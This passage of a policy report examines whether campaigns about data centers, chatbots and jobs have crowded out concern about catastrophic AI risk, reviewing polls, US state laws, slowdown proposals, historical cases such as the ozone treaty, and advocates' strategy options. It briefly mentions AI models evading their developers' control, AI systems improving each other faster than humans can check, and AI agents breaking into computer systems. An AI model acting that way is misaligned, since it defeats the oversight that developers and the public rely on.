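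Some people also revise their views after hearing the argument at length. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

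This audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the survey had no comparison group. It also measured belief, not willingness to act. Its result is compatible with Social Change Lab's, since people can think a disaster is likely and still see nothing useful to do about it, as Benford found among opponents of nuclear weapons.

*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and the project did not go ahead. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because marching takes more effort than signing. The townspeople also had a more achievable goal, since a local board can refuse a building permit but cannot stop superintelligence.

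None of these results shows crowding out. They rank arguments, and an argument about water can outperform one about extinction without making anyone less worried about extinction. An online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and others found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation, but a rule on energy use may do nothing about a dangerous model.

### Did fear of losing control halve?

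*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* also claims that a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A fall that steep, while other AI worries grew, would be the best evidence of crowding out in public opinion.

The claim conflicts with what the foundation's own researchers have written. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60 percent of people worried in various polls, citing Seismic's survey among them. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025 for the report it announced in *On the Razor's Edge*. One round of interviews cannot measure a two-year change, so the 67 percent presumably came from an earlier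 survey, perhaps with different questions or countries.

Wording alone could produce a fall of that size. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but only 29 percent were very concerned. Comparing everyone concerned in one year with only the very concerned in another would show a large fall even if opinion had not changed. "Loss of control" is also vague. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, divides it into three degrees of severity, and a person might worry about the mildest and dismiss the worst.

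Polls that repeat a question do not show that concern about catastrophic AI risk has halved. In 2016, only 5 percent of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise after six years of tracking. In the United States, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives.

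Many people still worried about catastrophic AI risk, but it was seldom their main concern. In a YouGov poll around the time of the 2023 summit, 18 percent of Britons said their first thought about AI was the danger to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, 16 percent of Americans polled in August 2025 named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, fewer than named an asteroid. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that more people worried about misinformation, job losses and privacy than about dangers to civilization.

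Extinction already trailed other AI worries in 2023, before the campaigns against data centers became nationally influential. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

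The evidence suggests that other AI worries have not crowded out public concern about catastrophe, though it covers opinion, not newspaper space. The number of people who worry about catastrophe has held steady or grown. Catastrophe probably makes up a smaller share of the argument than before, because so much new activity concerns data centers and children, but most of the people in those campaigns had never been active on extinction.

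### What the laws require

If present harms had crowded catastrophic risk out of legislation, laws on chatbots and electricity should have passed while laws on extreme danger stalled. Several American states passed both kinds:

| Law | Danger it addresses | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | catastrophe involving the most advanced models | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns |
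| New York RAISE Act (2025) | the same | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | the same | independent audit every year |
| California SB 243 (2025) | companion chatbots that harm children or suicidal users | tell users they may be talking to a machine, remind minors to take breaks, have a procedure for suicidal users |
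| Oregon POWER Act (2025) | higher electricity bills | make data centers pay for the power supply they need |
| Texas SB 6 (2025) | an overloaded electric grid | let the grid operator cut large new users' power in an emergency |

SB 53 defines the original concern quite precisely. A catastrophic risk is one in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This could happen, for example, if a model gave expert help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Companies must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Sanders's proposed halt on data centers might have missed such models.

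SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their precautions and report failures. It does not let the state stop them from training or releasing a dangerous model. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, whereas a person harmed by a companion chatbot can sue under SB 243.

The push to weaken New York's bill on catastrophic AI risk came from technology companies, not from parents' groups or neighbors of data centers. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After heavy lobbying by the companies, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

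California's history is less clear. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024, he objected that it covered the largest models regardless of whether companies used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In effect, he used an argument about present harms to reject a law on future ones. But industry opposition was at least as important, and he signed SB 53 a year later. He also rejected the strictest proposal on children. In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots would not foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behavior. On both catastrophic risk and children's safety, Newsom tended to accept disclosure rules and reject bans.

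State AI laws on present harms have fared better against federal efforts to override them than laws on catastrophic risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a federal law to override them, but told the drafters to exempt state rules on child safety and most of those on data centers. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* describes a draft in Congress that would freeze state rules on model development for three years, a freeze that would most affect laws like SB 53.

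Catastrophic risk is at a disadvantage without an exemption, but other AI worries didn't crowd it out. Trump exempted children and local building because large coalitions, including much of his own party, would have fought him over those issues. The ban on state AI laws that he supported in spring 2025 didn't exempt catastrophic risk either, and such a coalition defeated it.

Some campaigners hope that laws on present harms will also help prevent catastrophes, because laws aimed at either may require testing, incident reports and outside oversight. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* makes this argument but describes it as the least proven part of its case. The two California laws suggest that the overlap is small so far. SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's suicide prevention office how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports would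 not reveal that a model had helped someone design a virus.

Concern about catastrophic risk from AI gained ground in law. In early 2023 no American state had a statute on such risk, and by the summer of 2026 three did. These laws are weak, mainly because companies and governors resisted stronger ones.

### Calls to slow down

People inside the industry and government have kept demanding action on loss of control, and their demands have become more detailed. The best-known request of 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but companies ignored it.

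On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They left open when to use these tools to slow development. The request directly addresses the original concern that humans might lose control if AI systems improved each other faster than anyone could check them.

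In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies developing the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

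These proposals go well beyond SB 53, which gives no government the power to stop anything. David Sacks again called them "regulatory capture". A law that let the government block Anthropic's own training would be a risky way for the company to gain an advantage, but whether it gained one would depend on who ran the tests and which companies they covered.

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has been less eager to legislate at home. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter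 reported in December that he thought international principles should come first.

Influential people can keep a concern alive without public involvement and still achieve little, as did the biologists who ran their own oversight of dangerous experiments from 2011 to 2024. The calls of 2026 are evidence that the concern survived, but not that anyone acted on it. Events such as new models and reports of AI agents breaking into computer systems also helped prompt those calls, so neither campaigns about extinction nor campaigns about data centers fully explain them.

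At least one campaigner saw the calls as an opening. In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, Rose (2026) argued that politicians should respond to the companies' talk of a pause by halting data center construction. Rose dismissed Amodei's September essay as a set of voluntary actions designed by the industry itself. He thought a halt would make the pause real and give governments time to write rules. Rose reversed the usual order of absorption by using experts' fear of extinction to justify what the neighbors of data centers already wanted.

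The record on demands is more mixed than the record on law. More people now ask for measures that would reduce catastrophic risk than in 2023, and the measures they ask for are more specific. But the demands with the most supporters would be satisfied by a water study or a promise about electricity prices. There had never been a mass demand to control superintelligence for these to replace.

### Researchers and money

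In April 2026, the think tank IPPR described a growing British coalition against AI that included protests over extreme risks, disputes over copyright and campaigns for children's safety. Such a coalition could absorb the staff and money of its smaller groups. So far, groups worried about catastrophe mostly have more to spend than they did in 2023. Anthropic's money for the Public First network is the largest example, and the British government still pays its AI Security Institute to test advanced models. ControlAI, by contrast, used a full-time staff of three to persuade more than 100 British members of parliament to support safety measures.

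Research on which messages work costs too little to take much funding from safety research. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $52,750 for its experiments and said it could run a smaller version for $25,000.

Crowding out is most plausible in campaign spending. The Future of Life Institute has spent money and staff time on its allies' concerns, and the Center for AI Safety has done the same to launch Humans First. Both could have used those resources for campaigns about losing control of AI. Whether this set back work on that risk depends on what those campaigns would have achieved, and the message experiments suggest that advertisements about extinction would have led fewer people to act. The loss would be clearer if donors started funding work on chatbots and electricity bills instead of research on controlling advanced models.

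## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Existing coalitions took up most of these dangers, but the results range from stronger safety law to a concern that vanished. The table compares the cases and adds one more, the damage industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer. That issue went from a chemistry paper to an international treaty in 13 years, and the political demand hardly changed during that time.

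| Case | Original concern | Who took it up | How the demands changed | Law that followed | What became of the original concern | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Fallout; a reactor accident | Environmental, consumer and peace movements; Green parties | From safer reactors to none | Stricter US safety rules; German phase-out | Largely served | Accidents, high costs and weak demand |
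| Recombinant DNA | Escape of an altered microbe | Left-wing scientists, a city council, Rifkin | From containment to public control and limits on corporate ownership | Federal guidelines; local ordinances | Left politics but kept its professionals | The danger proved small |
| Gain-of-function research | Escape of a virus made more dangerous | Republicans | From case-by-case review to a funding ban, plus limits on work in China | Federal policy of 2026, not a statute | Advanced and distorted | The pandemic |
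| GM crops in Europe | Harm to wildlife; corporate control of seed | Environmental, consumer and farmers' groups | From field risks to labels, choice and small farming | Halt on approvals; labeling; national bans | Ecology mostly served within Europe, seed ownership hardly | Mad cow disease and distrust of officials |
| Nanotechnology | Runaway replicators; an arms race | Small activist networks, then regulators | From stopping molecular manufacturing to testing particles | Rules on chemicals and cosmetics | Lost | Scientists had already dismissed it |
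| Automation | Mass unemployment | Unions, civil rights groups, antipoverty reformers | From control of machines to retraining and income support | Retraining act of 1962; later tax credits | Faded, then returned in the 2010s | Unemployment fell |
| AI | Loss of human control; extinction | Neighbors of data centers, unions, parents' groups, populists | Data center halts and chatbot rules joined calls for limits on powerful models | State laws on both kinds of harm | Kept, with weak laws | Company lobbying, which explains the weakness |
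| Ozone | Chemicals destroying the ozone layer | Environmental groups, then the chemical industry | Hardly at all | Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Served | Profits from substitutes |

### Why the ozone demand survived

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise intact to that height. Radiation then breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. Rowland advocated early on for banning CFCs in spray cans. Consumers began to avoid them, and the United States adopted a partial ban in 1977.

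Interest then fell. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, from 16 percent a few years earlier. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, stopped funding its research on substitutes. Interest revived in 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. They later sped up the cuts and extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90. No country has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

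*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), projects that Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066. The size of the hole varies a good deal from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual polar winds and calculated that it would have been even larger without the controls. Emissions from chemical feedstocks, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

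Participants and scholars disagree about why the Montreal Protocol negotiations succeeded. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, gives most of the credit to scientists. He also says that his delegation refused to exaggerate and that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic claims. He may remember those groups too kindly, since in 1986 David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

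Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that a scientific consensus drove the treaty. The most important report on long-term ozone loss came out a year after the signing and did not settle the causes. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, meaning that it had a clearly identifiable solution. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available for various uses.

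DuPont's interests are the main rival explanation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) shows that CFCs had become barely profitable because the loss of the spray-can market left American makers with too many factories. DuPont expected the new substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. In September 1986, the American industry's lobby group accepted international controls. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy". It fits Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists, except that DuPont could profit only if the danger from CFCs shrank.

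Profit is only part of the explanation. DuPont's managers also expected strict American rules if they did nothing, and they wanted 20 to 30 years for the change when the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. Still, the demand probably stayed intact because the danger had one main cause that governments could remove. An environmentalist who feared skin cancer and an executive who wanted to sell substitutes could support the same rule. Opponents of GM crops or data centers have never had a single remedy that would satisfy all of them.

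### Absorption in mass politics

Existing coalitions usually absorb a risk once it reaches mass politics, but this is partly true by definition, since risks mostly get there through large organizations. The debate over gain-of-function research stayed among specialists until a pandemic gave Republicans a reason to take up the issue. Nanotechnology never reached mass politics in the United States, so it does not test the claim.

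Absorption changed what people demanded in most of the cases. Ozone is the clearest exception, because environmental groups wanted what Rowland wanted. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is a partial exception, because its supporters kept Forsberg's proposal largely intact but Congress later weakened it. The ozone and freeze demands were both short, and both named the thing to be stopped. Automation is a different kind of exception, because unions kept asking for what they already wanted.

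### Near, visible harms with someone to blame

Coalitions tend to choose harms that are close to home and have a culprit. Cooling towers, Monsanto's soya, Anthony Fauci and noisy data centers all fit this pattern. The nuclear freeze campaign does not, since nuclear war was neither near nor visible, though people could picture it. Ozone depletion fits only partly. Benedick recalls that most governments were unaware of or indifferent to a threat 30 miles up, but people had spray cans at home, and the word "hole" gave newspapers an image, which a slow decline in ozone had not.

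An event can draw attention to a technology's risks even if it did little harm or had little to do with the technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), which lists events that activists used to press for new rules, rates the harm from the Three Mile Island accident as too small to measure. It also rates mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly as having low relevance to GM crops, yet opposition to the crops rose sharply after both.

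Nanoparticles are the strongest counterexample, since they fitted this description well but hardly anyone outside France protested against them. Nearness and blame therefore seem to influence which part of a risk a coalition takes up, but they are poor predictors of whether any coalition will take up the risk at all.

### When experts and officials reject a concern

The nanotechnology and recombinant DNA cases support the view that a concern is lost mainly when experts or officials also reject it, although in the recombinant DNA case the experts had good evidence. The automation case supports it less well, because falling unemployment probably did more than the experts to end the alarm.

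The nuclear freeze is an exception to the rule, because House Democrats gave up much of the demand even though nobody in authority doubted that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. The rule also fails in the other direction, because a strong coalition can keep a concern in law against expert advice. Europe kept its restrictions on older GM crops after scientific reviews found the food no less safe than conventional food, and the 2026 ban on funding dangerous virus research came despite objections from many microbiologists.

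The ozone case suggests that what officials are willing to do matters more than whether experts agree. Grundmann's earlier article *Ozone and Climate* (2006) points out that governments adopted ambitious ozone rules under scientific uncertainty, but much more modest climate rules despite a large scientific consensus. American law made it easier to act on ozone under uncertainty. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act had let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer. The agency did not need proof, so when estimates of the damage fell, regulation slowed but the agency kept the power to resume it.

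### Halts won for other reasons

Shoppers and farmers won the European halt on GM crops for their own reasons, but it still kept most of those crops out of the fields that ecologists worried about. A halt can therefore reduce the original danger whatever its supporters' motives, if it covers the dangerous activity and that activity cannot easily move elsewhere.

Those conditions often fail. The 2025 suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, for example, barely affected research on viruses. Europe still imports GM soya from the Americas, and a data center blocked at one site may be built at another. Even a halt won for the right reason can be offset by activity elsewhere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because the spray-can ban shifted production abroad. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning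 and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use.

But the leak led American companies to complain that their European competitors had gained an unfair advantage, and Grundmann thinks this may explain why the American companies came to accept international controls. A halt in one country can thus create a business lobby for a wider one. The European halt on GM crops had no such effect, because American farmers were content to keep growing them.

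### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to test much. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a culprit existed or a substitute was available, can combine in 16 ways, and eight cases can cover at most half of them. The cases are also famous, and risks usually become famous through a large public fight, so the table omits risks that a ministry quietly fixed or that everyone forgot within a month. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) drew on ten cases from different countries and periods, but a study of oversight also leaves out technologies that nobody oversaw.

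Skeptics of AI risk choose their cases too. Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper alarms about beneficial inventions such as bicycles, elevators and radio. The investor Marc Andreessen has cited it as evidence of a clear pattern of panic, but a collection of false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) proposes a general "Tech Panic Cycle", in which fear rises, peaks and declines as the public gets to know a technology, and recommends holding off on rules aimed at generative AI. Fear of automation did decline that way. Worry about the ozone layer also declined, but after governments had removed most of the cause, and a graph of public fear would look much the same in both cases.

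People disagree about whether AI belongs in the same category as bicycles. The debate around *The Technology Bucket Error* is partly about whether weapons count when people say that technology has generally been good. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. That is a sensible reason to study them, but it does not make them representative.

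A case's end date also matters, especially for AI, the least finished case in the table. In December 2023, AI Impacts recorded no significant policy changes from the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Within three years, two administrations had rewritten the rules.

People also disagree about what the original concern was. If the first worry about GM crops was ecological, José Bové's farmers shifted the debate away from it, but if it was corporate control of seed, they stayed closer to it than Greenpeace did. The same problem arises in the dispute between researchers who study AI bias and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Most outcomes had several causes, and the last column of the table lists only the strongest explanation other than absorption.

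### How AI differs

AI matters far more to the economy than CFCs did. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, and technology companies and investors pledged a fifth of that sum to two political committees in a single election cycle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. Grundmann's work casts doubt on the consensus, but the alternatives mattered. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, whereas no AI company has a safe product that does everything its most powerful models do.

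Governments also want AI for war. Nuclear technology is the closest precedent, and nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Governments limited the spread largely by controlling things that inspectors could find, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy, but the chips and data centers behind it are physical. The campaigns over water and noise therefore happen to target the part of AI that is easiest to see and count.

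Ordinary people use AI directly, unlike reactors or virus laboratories. Most Europeans with a clear view of GM food saw no benefit in it, so they lost nothing by giving it up. Americans who gave up CFC sprays could switch to roll-on deodorant. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work has more to lose from a halt, and more ways to be harmed by the product. Mass use is therefore likely to produce both defenders of AI and new complaints for coalitions to take up.

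The last difference is that some of the people building AI say it could kill everyone. Molecular biologists also warned about their own experiments in 1974, but they paused the riskiest ones. DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. The heads of AI companies say the threat is real and keep building AI. Their warnings make it harder for officials to dismiss the concern as Smalley dismissed Drexler's machines, but they make critics suspect a commercial motive. DuPont's record is a reason not to treat self-interest as decisive, because the company's profits depended on a rule that reduced the danger.

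## What AI catastrophic-risk advocates could do

Other movements have already taken up AI, but people who campaign about catastrophic AI risk can decide how closely to work with them. They could persuade officials and companies quietly, build a separate movement about extinction, join broad coalitions and lead with present harms, or ally with others only on particular measures. Many organizations already mix these strategies.

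### Persuading officials quietly

For years, people who were worried about advanced AI mostly worked inside governments, think tanks and AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what this "inside game" achieved, including a transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order, parts of the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute.

One argument for working as policy insiders rather than building a mass movement is that nobody yet knows which rules will work. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out in September 2025 that a movement founded on stopping AI at the level of GPT-4 would already have been making an unworkable demand. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a mass movement may see the change as betrayal.

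*Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) proposes a gradual plan. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection. They would then build a closely supervised market in independent audits, and finally write narrow rules for the problems those audits revealed. Illinois took the second step in 2026 by requiring annual audits.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, asks what would happen if an audit found a system too dangerous. Leicht leaves that to the later rules. The reply starts from the view that only a global pause would make the risk acceptable, so it treats the plan as wasted time. The two writers disagree as much about how dangerous AI is as about tactics.

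Quiet victories have also proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on American policy, while wealthy people and organized interests had a substantial effect. This finding supports concentrating on elites, but the richest organized interests in AI policy are the AI companies.

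### A separate movement about extinction

PauseAI wants the public to demand a halt and understand why. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This condition lets people join for different reasons without changing what the group demands.

PauseAI UK's leader, Joseph Miller, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who combined work in Parliament with a popular campaign against a trade that was deeply embedded in the economy. They formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. Ending slavery itself took about three more decades, which is longer than people who expect superintelligence soon think they have.

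Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward more popular causes, such as hostility to large companies, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths. He also warns that if donors paid to create a movement, officials would dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured, and experts would be blamed for protesters' behavior.

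Events have since supported part of this forecast. Humans First shifted its focus mainly to data centers within months, and its opponents called it a front for effective altruism. But politicians do not seem to have dismissed the wider anger as fake, and voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure that November.

The risk from protesters' behavior is harder to judge. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Nonviolent confrontation can help moderates. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which let quieter groups win policy changes. Leicht replies that this works only if people can tell the moderates from the radicals, which is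 difficult when the same donors may fund both.

### Advice from the crop protests

Charlie Harrison's 2023 study of the European campaign against genetically modified crops ended with advice for AI protesters. He told them to talk about injustice instead of probabilities, and to blame company leaders who build AI despite admitting the danger, rather than capitalism or an arms race. He recommended an alliance with artists. He doubted that an alliance with campaigners against biased software would work, because they did not want a pause and some of them dismissed the risk of extinction. He also advised against sabotaging chip production.

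The advice about artists has held up well, because the actors' union endorsed California's SB 1047 and later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Blaming the companies is more awkward than it was in 2023, because many of their employees now want tools to slow AI development and Anthropic helps fund the campaign for stricter rules.

Harrison's comparison of biotechnology and AI lobbying is out of date. He estimated that biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate, though he warned that this could change. In 2025 technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two super PACs. The following spring, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that a new group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans. These plans for one election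 cycle exceed six years of biotechnology lobbying, even after inflation. By early November, however, the industry's groups had spent only a fraction of these sums. They had also spent less than the opposing groups that Anthropic helped to fund, whereas opponents of modified crops had no such backer.

Harrison thought the protesters' main weakness was a lack of political allies, and was unsure whether any policymaker supported a pause. Several do now. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, and Michigan elected a senator who had called for a ban on superintelligence. But American campaigners have no allies in the Trump administration comparable to the Greens in several governments who backed the opponents of genetically modified crops.

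### Joining broad coalitions

In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (June 2025), a Social Change Lab researcher argued for a broad movement and urged campaigners to link the Hollywood strikes, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and insiders' warnings about extinction. The technology founder who summarized Social Change Lab's trial drew a similar lesson from it in 2026, arguing that campaigners should start with harms that move people to act, rather than with extinction, and let experts turn the resulting pressure into rules.

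The founder's best historical example is Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. After the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on social media, public attention moved from bad content to the design of the platforms. The resulting law gave a regulator powers that the government has since extended to chatbots. This shows that a law prompted by one harm can grow to cover others, but in this case the others were also harms to internet users. The example is therefore weak evidence that a law on children's chatbots would grow to cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

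*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so people worried about extinction should help steer it. Leicht agrees about the movement but doubts these people can steer it. Labor and environmental groups have more members and lobbyists, so in the final bargaining the coalition might win a halt to construction but drop export limits or restrictions on internal use. He thinks a halt in the United States alone would be worse than no halt, because chips, money and talent would move abroad.

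The Sanders bill offers some evidence for each side. Most of its conditions come from older campaigns, as Leicht would expect, but it also includes export limits. Leicht objects that these do nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that move. Transformer calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition, but thinks it optimistic to expect technical experts alone to secure strong rules.

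Leicht also argued in March 2026 that radicals could not make moderates look reasonable, because no moderates wanted a milder version of a pause. Senators Warner and Fetterman had rejected the whole idea. By November, the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and Congress seemed likely to consider government approval for the most powerful models. The moderate position missing in March now exists, though the Sanders bill may have had nothing to do with this.

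Other critics of the industry fear losing their own issue in the same coalition. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local campaigns but worry that they obscure the power of AI companies. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

### Agreeing on one measure at a time

Leicht prefers narrow organizations that speak for a particular group. His example is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Similar groups for workers or artists could support testing, incident reporting or legal liability for their own reasons, without joining a movement about human extinction.

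The 2025 defeat of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws is the best precedent for a coalition, because the ban's opponents needed to agree only on what to stop. Writing a law together is harder. For example, the reports that California's chatbot law requires would not expose a dangerous advanced model. To serve both advocates concerned with chatbot harms and those concerned with catastrophic risk, a reporting law would have to cover suicides after conversations with a chatbot as well as models that evade their operators' control. Liability can cover many harms under one principle, but courts usually act after the damage is done, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

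All these measures are too weak for someone who believes only a global pause is enough, but they have an advantage for someone less certain, because no partner has to repeat another's claims.

### Should they join a protest about water?

Suppose residents oppose a data center because they think it will drain the local water supply. A group worried about extinction wants fewer data centers but thinks the water argument is exaggerated. Understanding AI also thinks it is exaggerated. Andy Masley is probably the best-known person to hold both opinions. He fears advanced AI, but in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) he argues that data centers do not use especially large amounts of resources. He has built an audience by correcting claims that they do, so he has a stake in the question too.

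Masley's main reason for not going along with the water argument is honesty. People who warn about extinction already ask the public to consider an extraordinary possibility. If they use a simple statistic they know is wrong, listeners have good reason to doubt the claims they cannot check. A legislator's scientific adviser can look up a building's water use in an afternoon, but must rely much more on trust to judge whether a future model might escape control. Masley also suspects that people who see AI as pure waste find it harder to believe it could become powerful.

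Stopping the site might achieve little anyway. Masley cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that if one state banned data centers for a year, AI progress would slow by about 5 to 10 hours, even if no company built the blocked projects elsewhere. Masley says companies train their most advanced models on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Restrictions on other data centers may make AI slower and more expensive to use without delaying the next model. However, he thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

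David Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, sees local campaigns as an indirect way to force a change in who sets the rules for AI. The industry's behavior partly supports both Karpf and Masley. Masley observes that companies seldom fight local opponents and instead build elsewhere, but Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* says that AI's financiers have increased their political spending because the local movement could shape national policy. These financiers seem to fear the movement more than the loss of any one site.

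The group's decision depends partly on its strategy:

- A group that relies on quiet persuasion should stay away, because its influence depends on officials trusting its facts. It could still give the town accurate figures.
- A separate movement could attend under its own banner and explain its own reasons. It would add to the crowd without endorsing the water claim, though reporters might not notice the difference.
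- A member of a broad coalition has the strongest reason to go, since its allies will remember who came. It can talk about present harms it believes in, such as higher electricity bills or secret negotiations with the town.
- A group that allies only on specific measures could skip the protest and campaign for a rule that makes companies disclose each site's water use, power use and largest AI training runs. Residents would learn whether their fear was justified, and regulators would learn where the most powerful models are being built.

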